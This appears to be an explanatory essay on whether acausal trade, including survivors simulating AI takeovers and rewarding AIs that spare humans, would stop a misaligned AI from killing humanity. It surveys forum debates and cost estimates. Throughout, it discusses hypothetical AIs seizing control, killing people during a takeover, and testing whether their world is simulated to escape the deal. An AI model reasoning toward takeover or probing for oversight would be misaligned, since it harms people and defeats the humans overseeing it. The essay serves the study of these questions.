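# Skeptical replies to the claim that acausal trade would save humanity from a misaligned AI

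## What acausal trade is and how it came to be offered as a reason for hope

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and people have developed it mostly on internet forums. Some of them have offered it as a reason for hope about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended and from what people want. If such an AI carried out a takeover, gaining decisive and lasting control over the world, nobody on Earth could stop it from killing everyone or offer it anything it could not take. The hope is that trade with parties outside our world might still give it a reason to keep people alive.

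The hope is that a civilisation somewhere else, human or alien, has built powerful AI and kept control of its future. That civilisation could give misaligned AIs some of what they want, on condition that they spare the people who made them. The two sides exchange no messages, so the AI has to infer that the offer exists, and the civilisation has to predict how the AI would respond to it.

### Trading without meeting

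A small case has the same structure. Ana lives in Oslo, and her mother's grave is in Lisbon. Ben lives in Lisbon, and his father's grave is in Oslo. They have never spoken and never will, but a mutual friend has described each of them to the other in great detail. Each could spend an afternoon tending the grave of the other's parent. Suppose each values a free afternoon at 1 and having their own parent's grave tended at 3. Each then gains 2 if both tend the graves and nothing if neither does.

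Ana's gardening has no effect in Lisbon, and Ben will never hear of it. She may still have a reason to do it if Ben tends her mother's grave only because he expects someone like Ana to tend his father's. Let *p* be the chance that Ben does his part if Ana is the sort of person who does hers, and *q* the chance that he does it if she is not. Tending is worthwhile for Ana when 3(*p* − *q*) is greater than 1, which means *p* must exceed *q* by more than one third. If Ben would tend the grave regardless, or never would, *p* and *q* are equal and Ana should not spend her afternoon gardening. The other party's generosity therefore gives an AI a reason to behave well only if that generosity depends on what the AI does.

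If Ana and Ben each tried to predict the other by running a full simulation, the simulations would nest without end. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), points to a method that takes less computation, in which the parties write arguments or proofs about each other. Suppose two programs follow the same rule, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of P existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate without having to run each other. This works for programs that can read each other's code, but it is much harder to say whether a civilisation could know a distant AI anywhere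 near that well.

### Other worlds and how to weigh them

In the AI case, the other party is somewhere no signal can reach. It might be in a region of our own universe too far away for light to get there. More often, writers have in mind Everett branches, the parallel histories that exist if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. Under that interpretation, when a quantum event has two possible outcomes, both happen, each in its own branch, and the branches then develop separately. If humanity's success with AI depends on enough small accidents, it succeeded in some branches and failed in others.

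Branches do not all count equally. Measure is the weight given to a branch, world or observer when there are too many to simply count. If a quantum event has a 90% and a 10% outcome, the branches with the likelier outcome together have nine times the measure of the others, however finely each group is divided. Quantum mechanics gives a rule for assigning these weights, but people disagree about which of several rules to use outside it.

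Base reality is a world that is not a simulation. A rich civilisation could run many simulations of a planet on which an AI has just seized power. An AI inside a good enough simulation would see exactly what an AI in base reality sees.

Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about which observer one is likely to be, or which world one is likely to be in. If there were 99 simulated takeovers for every real one, an AI following a common rule would put its chance of being in base reality at 1 in 100. But that figure need not determine what the AI does, because the AI may care far more about what happens in the one real case.

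### The hitchhiker at the cash machine

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should keep a bargain of this kind. The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is very good at reading people, and will take the hitchhiker to town only in return for $100 from a cash machine there. The hitchhiker has no cash and no way to sign anything binding. The dispute is over whether the hitchhiker should pay after reaching town, when the rescue is already over.

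Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose by what one's act physically causes. At the cash machine, paying would only lose the hitchhiker $100, so a causal reasoner refuses. The driver predicts this and doesn't offer the lift. Updateless decision theory is the view that one should follow the policy that looked best before learning which situation one is in. In the desert, "pay if rescued" looks like the better policy, so an updateless reasoner pays, and therefore gets the lift. If the hitchhiker values survival at $1 million, paying is the better policy even if the driver's predictions are right only slightly more than half the time.

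The updateless view is still disputed. Anthony DiGiovanni and Wei Dai argued over this case in the comments on David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). DiGiovanni cares only about the world that turns out to be real, and held that the person at the cash machine has different incentives from the person in the desert. Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, found it puzzling that an earlier self with less information should want to overrule a later self with more. He also wrote that he no longer fully endorses the theory, which has a number of open problems, but thinks it is better than any other specific approach he knows.

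Both sides of the proposed trade are like Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine, who has already been rescued and must decide whether to pay the driver. The AI already controls the planet, and giving resources to a distant AI would not make the surviving civilisation any safer. On a strictly causal view, each should keep what it has.

Simulations solve this problem for the AI, but not for the survivors. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation has a causal reason to behave, since whoever runs the simulation can see what it does and reward it. Matolcsi gave this as his reason for wanting survivors to run real simulations rather than just reason about what AIs would do. He thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will reason causally, as he believes many people do. The survivors must still be willing to reward the AI after the fact.

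### From Nelson's promise to Matolcsi's post

The earliest version Matolcsi knew of came from Rolf Nelson, who wrote in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines. Nelson imagined that in 2040 either a friendly AI or a rogue AI arrives. The rogue's only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson proposed to promise publicly, in advance, that if the friendly AI came, he would have it build a copy of the rogue, with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy up to the point of decision. He would switch off the copy if it went ahead with destroying mankind, and let it finish its calculation if it spared mankind. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the promise on the internet and could not be sure whether it was real or a copy. Nelson added a promise to ask the friendly AI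 which promise would have worked best, and then to act as though he had made that one.

In a blog post that December, Nelson called the scheme a possible "last line of defense" and listed six ways it could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before considering that it might be in a simulation, or its makers might build in an axiom that its world is real. It might also have a goal that refers only to things outside any simulation, or an aversion to being manipulated. He thought people would have to be pretty lucky for the plan to work, but that it might be worth trying because so much was at stake.

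The same blog credits a 2004 thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga as a precursor. In it, a villain named Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil ought to surrender because he can't tell which of the two he is. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not surrender in that position.

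Both are closer to threats than to trades. Other contributors to the SL4 thread reworked Nelson's plan into a more mutual one, in which friendly and rogue AIs all model one another and each gives up a little for the others' sake. The idea has mostly survived in that form.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the name "anthropic capture" for influencing an AI by making it think it is probably inside a simulation. He raised it as a complication in judging whether rewards could control an AI, not as a plan. He noted that a young AI using only a sliver of one planet's resources would be easy to simulate in huge numbers, so it might well take the possibility seriously. Its response would depend on its goals. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might act as if its world were real even while thinking it probably was not, because it could make very many only in a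 real world. An AI that wanted just forty-five paperclips could have them inside a simulation, so it would have good reason to please the simulators. The first kind of AI is harder to influence this way, and later proposals try to do so by offering it rewards outside the simulation.

By 2022 the general hope was common enough that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long pessimistic about AI, wrote an essay against it, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He argued that an AI trades when it expects to gain, and that people who have just lost control of one have almost nothing it needs. Much of the essay concerns hopes of getting half the reachable universe. A commenter asked about a smaller hope, payment from nearby Everett branches where humanity had succeeded. Soares raised several difficulties but, as Matolcsi reads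 the exchange, grudgingly allowed that it might work.

In a 2023 comment on another Soares post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought that with so little at stake for the AI, even odd decision-theoretic arguments for cooperation become "quite strong", since people would give up far more than a billionth of a universe to survive. Soares replied that he was not claiming with high confidence that humanity would get nothing, and that he had not thought about it much because a small refuge matters so little compared with losing everything else.

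Matolcsi's post of 29 September 2024 restarted the dispute. He complained that critics had rebutted weak versions of the argument while nobody had written out the strong one, so he did. In his version, a civilisation that succeeds with AI simulates takeovers and rewards the AIs that leave their humans alone. He said he published the post mainly to leave evidence for a future AI that some people really would give such rewards. Nelson had made the same kind of promise publicly seventeen years earlier. The post drew 173 comments, including Soares's.

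### Three claims under one name

People in these threads often talk past each other, because "the trade works" can mean any of the following:

1. Trade of this kind is possible in principle: there could be an AI and a surviving civilisation so placed that each does better by keeping the bargain.
2. It would save people here, if a misaligned AI took over this world.
3. Anyone now alive may rely on it, in deciding how much to worry or what to work on.

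The easiest claim to grant is that acausal trade could work in principle. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, dismissed the mass simulations in Matolcsi's plan as mostly a distraction, but in the same comment allowed that acausal trade could probably get humanity a planet in worlds where it had lost. Soares also thought the simulations added nothing, and that the plan depended entirely on whether surviving branches had enough resources to offer in exchange.

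Saving people here requires much more. Survivors with enough measure have to exist and choose to keep their side of the trade, and the particular AI that wins has to reason in a way that makes their doing so count. Matolcsi also warned that the violence of the takeover itself could be especially deadly, so a great many people might already be dead by the time an AI kept the bargain.

Hardly anyone defends relying on acausal trade. Matolcsi called his own proposal "definitely not a surefire defense" and told readers not to become complacent. Critch was sympathetic, in *Acausal normalcy*, to the idea that distant civilisations might share norms of conduct, but denied that such norms solve the problem of humanity's survival or make it less important.

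The skeptics mostly don't dispute that acausal trade is possible in principle. A skeptic who thinks the survivors would have too little to offer is denying that the trade would save people here. Someone who thinks the whole calculation is too uncertain to act on can leave that question open and still deny that anyone should count on being saved.

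## The case that trade would spare some people

The argument for expecting a misaligned AI to spare people is that keeping them alive would take almost none of its resources, while many people would give up a great deal for it. If civilisations in other branches have enough to offer the AI in return, both sides would gain from a trade. Matolcsi's proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* starts from a civilisation that has already succeeded.

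### Ten planets for one

Suppose that in some branch humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its aims, then spreads through space until it meets aliens or reaches the limit set by cosmic expansion. Matolcsi wants those people to use a small part of their resources to run a large number of simulations. Each would contain a society about to build powerful AI, and in each an AI would get the chance to take over. The simulations only have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to seize a planet and can't yet build the vastly larger minds that might see through the deception. If computers weren't good enough for this, the survivors could let life evolve on real planets under a screen of fake stars, and watch.

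When a simulated AI takes over, the survivors look at what it does next. It may stop anyone from building a rival, but otherwise it must leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and they can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, with only as much interference as it takes to stop them from wiping themselves out. It must make this change before it is smart enough or knows enough to find out whether its world is real, and trying to find out first counts as a breach.

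An AI that complies gets ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes short of torturing anyone. If an AI harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, the survivors step in and stop it, and at best it then gets a server to run on. Matolcsi's post also lists rough rewards for cases in between. He would take something off the ten planets for each person the AI killed during the takeover. He would still give it two planets if it left some human population permanently alive and free, or if it killed everyone physically but kept scans of their brains running, provided the scans had experiences like those of the original people. Improvements to life on Earth that the inhabitants did not really object to could earn it another ten.

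An AI that has just seized the real Earth has to decide whether to spare people without knowing whether it is one of the simulated AIs. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it values every planet alike. By sparing people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is one of these simulations. If *s* is the probability it gives to being in such a simulation, sparing people is the better choice when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is more than one in eleven. Matolcsi expects *s* to be well above that, because the survivors can run many simulated takeovers for every real one, though people disagree about whether an AI should count simulations in this way.

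The timing of the rewrite matters because the AI's expectation of a reward may fade. As it conquers more of the universe, it will find it less plausible that somebody is simulating all of it, and it may eventually become almost sure that nobody will reward it. If it rewrote itself before expanding, the rule against harming people will already be in its code.

Matolcsi intends the offer as a reward, not a threat. He thinks threatening an AI with something terrible would be wrong, and that a clever AI might ignore the threat anyway. He therefore wants every simulated AI, including those that refuse the deal, to be better off for having existed.

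Matolcsi also hoped to get more than a planet from some AIs. An AI whose main goal was survival would have a lot to lose if its world were a simulation. He proposed guaranteeing its survival if it handed power to a successor loyal to humanity. Merely sparing people would give it a 50% chance of survival, and refusing would leave it with at most 25%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments that an AI open to this offer would also be open to it from everyone else who runs simulations, so humanity should not expect a huge win. Matolcsi agreed that this part would probably fail, which leaves the smaller request for one planet.

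### The same bargain without simulations

Greenblatt's own version of the argument relies on accurate prediction rather than simulations. The survivors work out which kinds of AI took over in the branches where humanity failed, and which of those AIs would spare people if they expected payment for it. They then spend some of their resources on what those AIs want. For a paperclip AI, they would turn some of their planets into paperclips. The AI never receives the payment or learns that it was made. It predicts that survivors will behave this way, and it spares the people in its branch because there will then be more paperclips in reality as a whole.

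This works only for certain AIs. A purely causal reasoner would ignore the offer. The AI's goals must also be roughly linear in resources, so that it still values a small gain however much it already has, and they must extend to places it will never see. Each side must also predict the other well enough that what the AI gets in return depends on whether it spares people, just as Ben's gardening had to depend on Ana's.

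For an AI like this, the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi accepted that the survivors could equally well run a million simulations and give the AI ten planets for each, or make one prediction and give it ten million planets. He kept the simulations partly to account for AIs that reason causally, and partly because running one may be the only way to get a reliable prediction. Greenblatt noted that predicting an AI without running it, if survivors can do so, avoids the moral risk of creating something that can suffer.

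The survivors also have to know what to offer the AIs. One commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits to specify which misaligned AI a planet ends up with. That makes about 10³⁰ possible AIs, far too many for one civilisation to trade with. Matolcsi replied that each civilisation can pick one kind of AI at random, using a quantum event so that different branches pick different kinds. Suppose paperclip AIs rule one in a thousand of the lost branches. If the random choice matches the real frequencies, one in a thousand surviving branches will make paperclips for them. Paperclip AIs then receive a thousandth of the total they would have received if every AI wanted paperclips, but they also give up only a thousandth as much in total by sparing people, so the bargain is as good as before.

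### Why both sides could gain

Both sides can gain because they value the same planet very differently. Someone might give ten good fields for the one with the family house on it, and a dealer who prices land by the acre would gladly accept. A paperclip AI is like the dealer. It values Earth only as material, so ten planets elsewhere are worth ten times as much to it. Matolcsi said he would give a galaxy in the branches where humanity won to keep Earth in the branches where it lost.

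A commenter asked why a misaligned AI elsewhere couldn't do the same by running its own simulations and rewarding AIs that made paperclips. Matolcsi answered that an AI with linear goals would gain only one planet's worth of paperclips from Earth, so it would never give up more than one planet for it, while people who want Earth as a home would give up far more. He expected few parties other than humanity to have a special interest in Earth.

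The trade does not suit everyone's values. It is a loss for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, because it gives up ten planets that could have held flourishing people to save one. Matolcsi has some sympathy with that view, but he also doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he thinks enough people feel the same way. The survivors would not all have to agree, since those who cared about the lost branches could give up part of their own share. Greenblatt said only that people, and perhaps aliens too, probably would make the trade, not that they should.

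### What sparing people would cost

A single planet is a very small part of what an AI could have. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the part of space that anyone starting from here could still influence the "affectable universe". This region contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, so one star with all its planets is at most about one part in 10²¹ of the total.

The AI would probably lose more from delay. An AI in a hurry might turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and the fastest way to do that would probably leave the planet uninhabitable. Working around the inhabitants would delay the probes. Every year, the expansion of space carries about three more galaxies out of reach, according to the figure Matolcsi takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) put the yearly loss at about one part in five billion and thought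 it too slow to justify a desperate rush.

An AI that delays its expansion could lose more if there are aliens, because they may take space it could have had. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would have conquered Earth already. He concludes that the AI loses at most one part in 100 million by waiting a year. He doesn't show the step, but he seems to assume that the AI's reach shrinks by about one light-year in 100 million. In percentage terms, volume shrinks about three times as fast as radius, so the ceiling may be nearer three parts in 100 million, and the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

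A year may also be too pessimistic. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by more like a month. He thought the delay should be hours or days if AI progress is very fast, as people at Soares's institute commonly expect. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually reach.

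The share of its resources that an AI would give up also depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks that protecting Earth's environment would take the most, though still probably under a billionth. Boiling the oceans and keeping people in shelters would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. An AI with a weak motive might well choose one of the last two options, and many people would not regard that as a rescue.

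Habryka thought these sums left out the risk that, during a year of holding back, someone might build another hostile AI or an asteroid might strike, and the AI could lose everything. Matolcsi agreed that an AI could be very violent until its position was secure, but could not see why hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step in securing it. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from human interference for much less than a trillionth of its resources. That is plausible if the AI has already won, but much less so while it is still fighting.

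Christiano's point about odd arguments for cooperation applies to any slight reason for keeping people alive, because doing so would take so little of the AI's resources. Humans often act on such slight reasons. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods that they are pretty sure don't exist. A trade with other branches could be one such reason, and some faint concern for people left over from the AI's training could be another. But Christiano recognised that slight reasons could also lead the AI to kill people, for example if it slightly preferred them dead or wanted Earth in particular as the site for a giant data centre.

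### Whether the offer is large enough

Greenblatt gave a numerical example of the bargain in a comment on Matolcsi's post. He imagined two universes of equal measure, one controlled by humans and one by an AI. The AI gives up less than one hundred-millionth of its own universe by sparing people, and gets one millionth of the human universe in return. It receives at least a hundred times what it gives up, and ends up with slightly more than one universe's worth of resources. Greenblatt chose generous figures to avoid arguments about the margin, and thought much less would probably be enough.

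Soares had at first read Matolcsi's proposal as a demand that the AI give up the universe. After Greenblatt corrected him, he set out the condition under which the offer is worth something. Suppose humanity survives in 1/X of reality and spends 1/Y of its resources there on the AI's goals. An AI that weighs each branch by its measure will value the offer at

1/X × 1/Y = 1/(XY)

of a universe. The AI gains by the trade if this is more than it costs to spare people. (To be exact, the AI bears the cost only in the branches it rules, which are 1 − 1/X of the total. That halves the cost when the odds are even, as in Greenblatt's two universes, and hardly matters when X is large.)

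Greenblatt suggested 100 for X and a million for Y. His X was for evolved life of every kind, assuming that it controls about 1% of reality and that some of it would give up resources to save strangers, perhaps through an insurance pool among civilisations. With those numbers the offer is worth 1/100 million, which equals Matolcsi's ceiling for a year's delay. The table compares this with the case where survivors are much rarer.

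| Share of reality where survivors exist | Share of their resources they pay | Value of the offer | One planet (under 1 in 10²¹) | A year's delay, no aliens (1 in 5 billion) | A year's delay at Matolcsi's ceiling (1 in 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | one millionth | 1 in 100 million | covered | covered | only just covered |
| 1 in a billion | one millionth | 1 in 10¹⁵ | covered | not covered | not covered |
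| 1 in a billion | everything | 1 in a billion | covered | covered | not covered |

In the second row, the offer is still worth about a million star systems. That is more than enough to compensate an AI for sparing a planet, but ten million times too little to compensate it for a year's delay at Matolcsi's upper bound. Matolcsi granted that if the chance of success were one in a billion, it would be "rough" to compensate an AI for a year's delay. The original offer of ten planets is also too small to make up for the delay. He had said that the number was made up and that the survivors should offer more to an AI that cared about lost time. Greenblatt thought they should offer between a billionth and a ten-millionth of their resources.

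Survivors could give up this much without ruining anyone. Matolcsi imagined them dividing the reachable universe equally among everyone now alive. One part in 100 million would then be the combined share of 80 people, and if success and failure were equally likely, 80 donors could cover a year's delay. If the odds of success were 1 in 100 and Y were a million, 8,000 people would have to give everything they had. At one in a billion, all eight billion people together would not have enough to reach Matolcsi's ceiling. The optimists therefore need survivors to be reasonably common, which Soares doubted.

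### What the optimists concede

The trade offers people little protection during the takeover. An AI that kills during the fighting loses part of its reward, but the reward is tiny compared with the universe it is fighting for. If killing a billion people raised its chance of victory by one in a million, it would gain a millionth of a universe in expectation, as much as the whole reward in Greenblatt's calculation. Matolcsi expected that an AI would not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that the trade would not deter it from bombing the United States if that helped it win.

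Redwood Research lists several ways that small incentives to spare people can also fail after the takeover. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it values. Several AIs might be racing each other to expand, so any that stopped to protect people would lose a substantial part of its share. Or an AI might have a slight reason to keep people alive but never act on it, as human organisations often fail to do small, easy things unrelated to their main work.

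Some AIs might want things that no decent civilisation would provide. Matolcsi thinks the survivors could often find a substitute. For example, if an AI loved fox-hunting, they could offer it thirty planets instead of ten on condition that it hunted only robot foxes that feel nothing. But he accepts that no compromise may be possible with some AIs, and that such an AI would destroy the Earth.

Even if the bargain holds, humanity keeps one planet and loses almost everything else it might have had. Matolcsi calls this loss a huge tragedy on the view that more resources allow more good. He argues against being nearly certain that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone.

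## The objection that the losing side has too little to offer

Soares wrote his 2022 essay to correct a confusion he often encountered. People hear that agents who use updateless or similar reasoning cooperate well with each other, and they conclude that such agents are friendly. Soares answered that these agents cooperate only when they gain from it, and that they gain only when the other party's choice depends on theirs. Such an AI could keep its word to an equal who understood its mind and still take everything from people who did not understand it.

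### Good cooperators and rocks

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows the difference. A player can take two boxes, or leave the one that holds $1,000 and take only the other. A predictor has put $1 million in the other box only if it expected the player to leave the $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, leaving the $1,000 is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both boxes is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it is better whenever *p* is above 50.05%. Soares then imagined a host who fills both boxes whatever the player is going to do, in which case the same reasoning leads the player to take both.

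Soares compared people who release an AI they don't understand to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. A rock can't change its move in response to the other player, so a good cooperator gains nothing by being nice to it. Suppose someone has a paperclip AI in a locked box and wants half the universe for letting it out. After looking over its code, they put the chance of an honest deal at 50%, and they open the box because an expected quarter of the universe seems better than anything the next AI will offer. But an AI that means to cheat looks the same to them, so it also gets out, and it makes twice as many paperclips as an honest one would. The deal works only if the person can tell the two apart, and Soares thought that anyone who could read a mind that well could probably build a safe AI instead.

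Promising to run simulations doesn't help if people demand half the universe. Suppose they promise to use some of their half to run many copies of the AI, and to reward good behaviour with 1% of the universe. The AI gets the whole universe if it refuses and 51% of it if it agrees.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt agreed that these were good arguments against an AI handing over a large share of what it has. He objected that Soares seemed to be arguing against any share, however small, and he didn't think the arguments supported that conclusion.

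Near the end of his essay, Soares considered the small request, for a single star. He answered that a superintelligence could gather enough evidence to be almost certain that the people who released it had never been able to tell whether it would reciprocate. That is convincing about those people, but the survivors in another branch have a superintelligence of their own and plenty of time to work out what the AI would do. They can make their offer depend on its behaviour. Soares's account of cooperation therefore leaves the trade possible, and the dispute becomes how much the survivors could offer.

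### A billionaire's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute (MIRI), argued in 2024 that even a tiny request would fail. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he supposed that a superintelligence builds a shell around the Sun to catch all its light. Earth covers about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the AI would lose that share of the light if it left a hole for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

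People couldn't count on earning the money either. Yudkowsky discussed the law of comparative advantage, by which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 of both for itself, they work 26 and 50 hours. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they get the same food for 25 and 45 hours of work. But the law doesn't guarantee that the Sylvanians' labour is worth more to Freedonia than their land. Horses went to glue factories when cars arrived, because feeding a horse enough to keep it alive isn't always profitable.

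A seller also needs a buyer who can't get the goods more cheaply elsewhere. Even if a cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he wouldn't pay $77 for it, because he can buy the same cookie for less in a shop.

The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence). Several commenters there complained that Yudkowsky had chosen an easy target. One pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. Another thought a better comparison was someone who loses a company that makes $77 a year in a hostile takeover and asks the new owner to keep paying them the $77 as a pension. Yudkowsky had said explicitly that he was refuting only the claim that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is large.

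His argument matters to acausal trade because it implies that the AI must be offered something in return for sparing people, even if sparing them would take few resources. The rest of the argument doesn't count against such a trade, and some of it supports one. An AI that wants paperclips everywhere can't make any in another branch, so the survivors there are offering something it can't get for itself, unlike a cookie it could buy in a shop. MIRI's essay also compares the AI to a chess program that fights for every pawn. But chess programs will give up a pawn for something better, and an AI that wouldn't give people $77 worth of sunlight for free would presumably accept $78 for it.

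### A 20% chance is not 20% of the branches

Soares's main reason for thinking the survivors would have little to offer is that people misread their own estimates. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of succeeding with AI may assume that it succeeds in a fifth of all Everett branches. In a comment that Matolcsi quoted, Soares pointed out that the first does not imply the second.

We don't know how hard it is to build a safe AI, or how sensibly governments would respond if the public became alarmed, but the answers may be much the same in nearly every branch that starts from here, as Soares suspects. Suppose someone who has never seen the engineers' drawings of an old bridge gives it a 20% chance of holding a 40-tonne truck. If the steel is too thin, the bridge collapses in practically every branch in which the truck drives onto it. The 20% reflects what this person doesn't know about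 the steel, not the share of branches in which the bridge holds.

The difference matters a great deal to an AI that has already won. Suppose there is a 20% chance that building a safe AI is easy and all but one branch in a million succeed, and an 80% chance that it is hard and only one in a million succeeds. The AI knows that its own branch failed, which is a million times more likely if the problem is hard. The chance that the problem was easy therefore falls from one in five to about one in four million, and the AI should expect to find survivors in little more than a millionth of the branches. If luck had decided the outcome instead, and a fifth of the branches had succeeded, the AI would learn nothing about that fraction from its own victory, and there would be plenty of survivors to trade with.

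One commenter, James Faville, argued that an AI need not reason this way. He thought an updateless AI might weigh the survivors by the chance it would have given them before it learned how hard the problem was. Greenblatt took Soares to put the risk of takeover at about 85%, so the survivors would then count for around 15%, and the division of branches would hardly matter. The AI would accept offers from civilisations that might turn out not to exist in any branch. Faville argued that this could still be a good bargain, because they might offer very generous terms.

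That would largely answer Soares's objection, but only if the AI ignores facts it has worked out about computer science as well as facts it has observed. Nobody has a settled theory of how to do that, as Soares, who favours this family of decision theories, said during the exchange.

### Seventy-five coin flips

To show how little the survivors might have, Soares supposed that humanity was 75 lucky accidents away from success, each of them a quantum event with even odds. The share of branches in which all 75 go the right way is

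2⁻⁷⁵ ≈ 1 / (4 × 10²²).

There are roughly 4 × 10²² stars within reach, on a generous count. So if the survivors spent every star they had on the AI's goals, an AI that weighs branches by their measure would value the whole payment at about one star. In terms of the condition 1/(XY), X is 2⁷⁵ and Y is 1. (With Ord's minimum of 10²¹ stars, the survivors would reach this point after about 70 coin flips.)

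Matolcsi read the number as an estimate and replied in his post that he didn't believe humanity's chances were nearly that small. Soares explained that he meant it as a threshold, the point at which a whole universe would no longer be enough to trade for a single star. When Matolcsi pressed him, Soares guessed that it would take more than 75 flips to save a doomed Earth starting from today, but said he hadn't thought about it in detail and an argument could change his mind.

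The survivors could have too little to offer well before 75 coin flips, because they must also compensate the AI for its delay. If the AI loses one part in 5 billion of its resources by waiting a year, survivors who give everything they have can cover that loss only if success is at most 32 coin flips away. At Matolcsi's ceiling of one part in 100 million, the limit is 26. If they give only a millionth of what they have, as Greenblatt suggested, the limits fall to 12 and 6. Each halving of the delay allows one more flip, so shortening it from a year to a day would add about eight.

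A skeptic can therefore rely on odds much less extreme than 2⁻⁷⁵. Twenty unlucky flips would be enough to make a modest offer too small, unless the AI can work around people within hours.

### How long ago the rescuers branched off

Soares saw a further problem in identifying which survivors would be willing to give up resources for a rescue. People in branches that split from ours only recently would care very much, because they are nearly the same people as those who died here, with the same names and memories. But if the split came only after self-replicating factories had begun to cover the Earth, humanity survives in almost none of those branches.

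Other branches separated from ours long ago. Quantum events can change who is born within fifty years, and over much longer periods they could change which species builds AI. More of these branches may survive, because their luck has had more time to differ from ours. But their inhabitants have less reason to care about us and many other doomed populations to consider. Soares thought that branches that separated at an intermediate date would have some of both problems.

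When Soares wrote of branches that separate at "the last minute", Matolcsi at first thought he meant sixty seconds. Even over about five years, Matolcsi found a probability as low as 2⁻⁷⁵ very surprising, because the world seems too chaotic for such long odds. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip production, and the president of El Salvador might legalise experiments to produce more intelligent children, which might then work. Matolcsi thought this combination unlikely, but far more likely than 75 coin flips all coming up heads.

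Matolcsi also questioned the claim that early branches have too many others to save. There are many lost branches to save, but there are also many early branches to save them, so only the ratio matters. If 1% of the branches that lead from some date survive, there are 99 lost branches for each survivor, whether the date is five years ago or five thousand. That seems right. Looking further back helps if it raises the share of branches that survive, but those survivors care less about us.

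Greenblatt doubted that their concern would fade very fast. Many people now alive were born more than 35 years ago, so they also exist in branches that split off 35 years ago, and he thought they would care about those other versions of themselves and their children. He guessed that a split that old would reduce what they were willing to give by less than a factor of ten.

Soares was more doubtful that an earlier date would raise the share of survivors enough. He was skeptical that, if our civilisation fails, humanity survives in close to 1% of the branches that split from ours in the past 12,000 years. He thought one would have to go back at least a generation and then rely on changes in the weather that happened to produce an unusually capable population. He was willing to grant Greenblatt's figure of 1% of reality for evolved life of every kind, but he doubted that such life would spend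 a millionth of its wealth on saving aliens in general when it could save its own close relatives instead.

Matolcsi and Soares also disagreed about how much we would contribute to our own rescue. Matolcsi thought that our decision to pay if we win is evidence that others will pay too, so in a sense it helps save us. Soares compared us to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. He thought the child deserves almost no credit, though the child and the fireman may reason a little alike. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a rescue by a distant and much more competent civilisation, but rejected it for one by genetic copies of people now alive, whose decisions would closely resemble ours.

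### If the outcome is fixed, why work on safety?

Matolcsi couldn't see how Soares reconciled such tiny odds with his own career. Which child a couple conceives depends on quantum events, so Soares exists in some branches and a sibling exists in his place in others. If half a century of quantum events can change humanity's chances by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, having Soares instead of the sibling changes them by no more than that. Matolcsi argued that Soares would then do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

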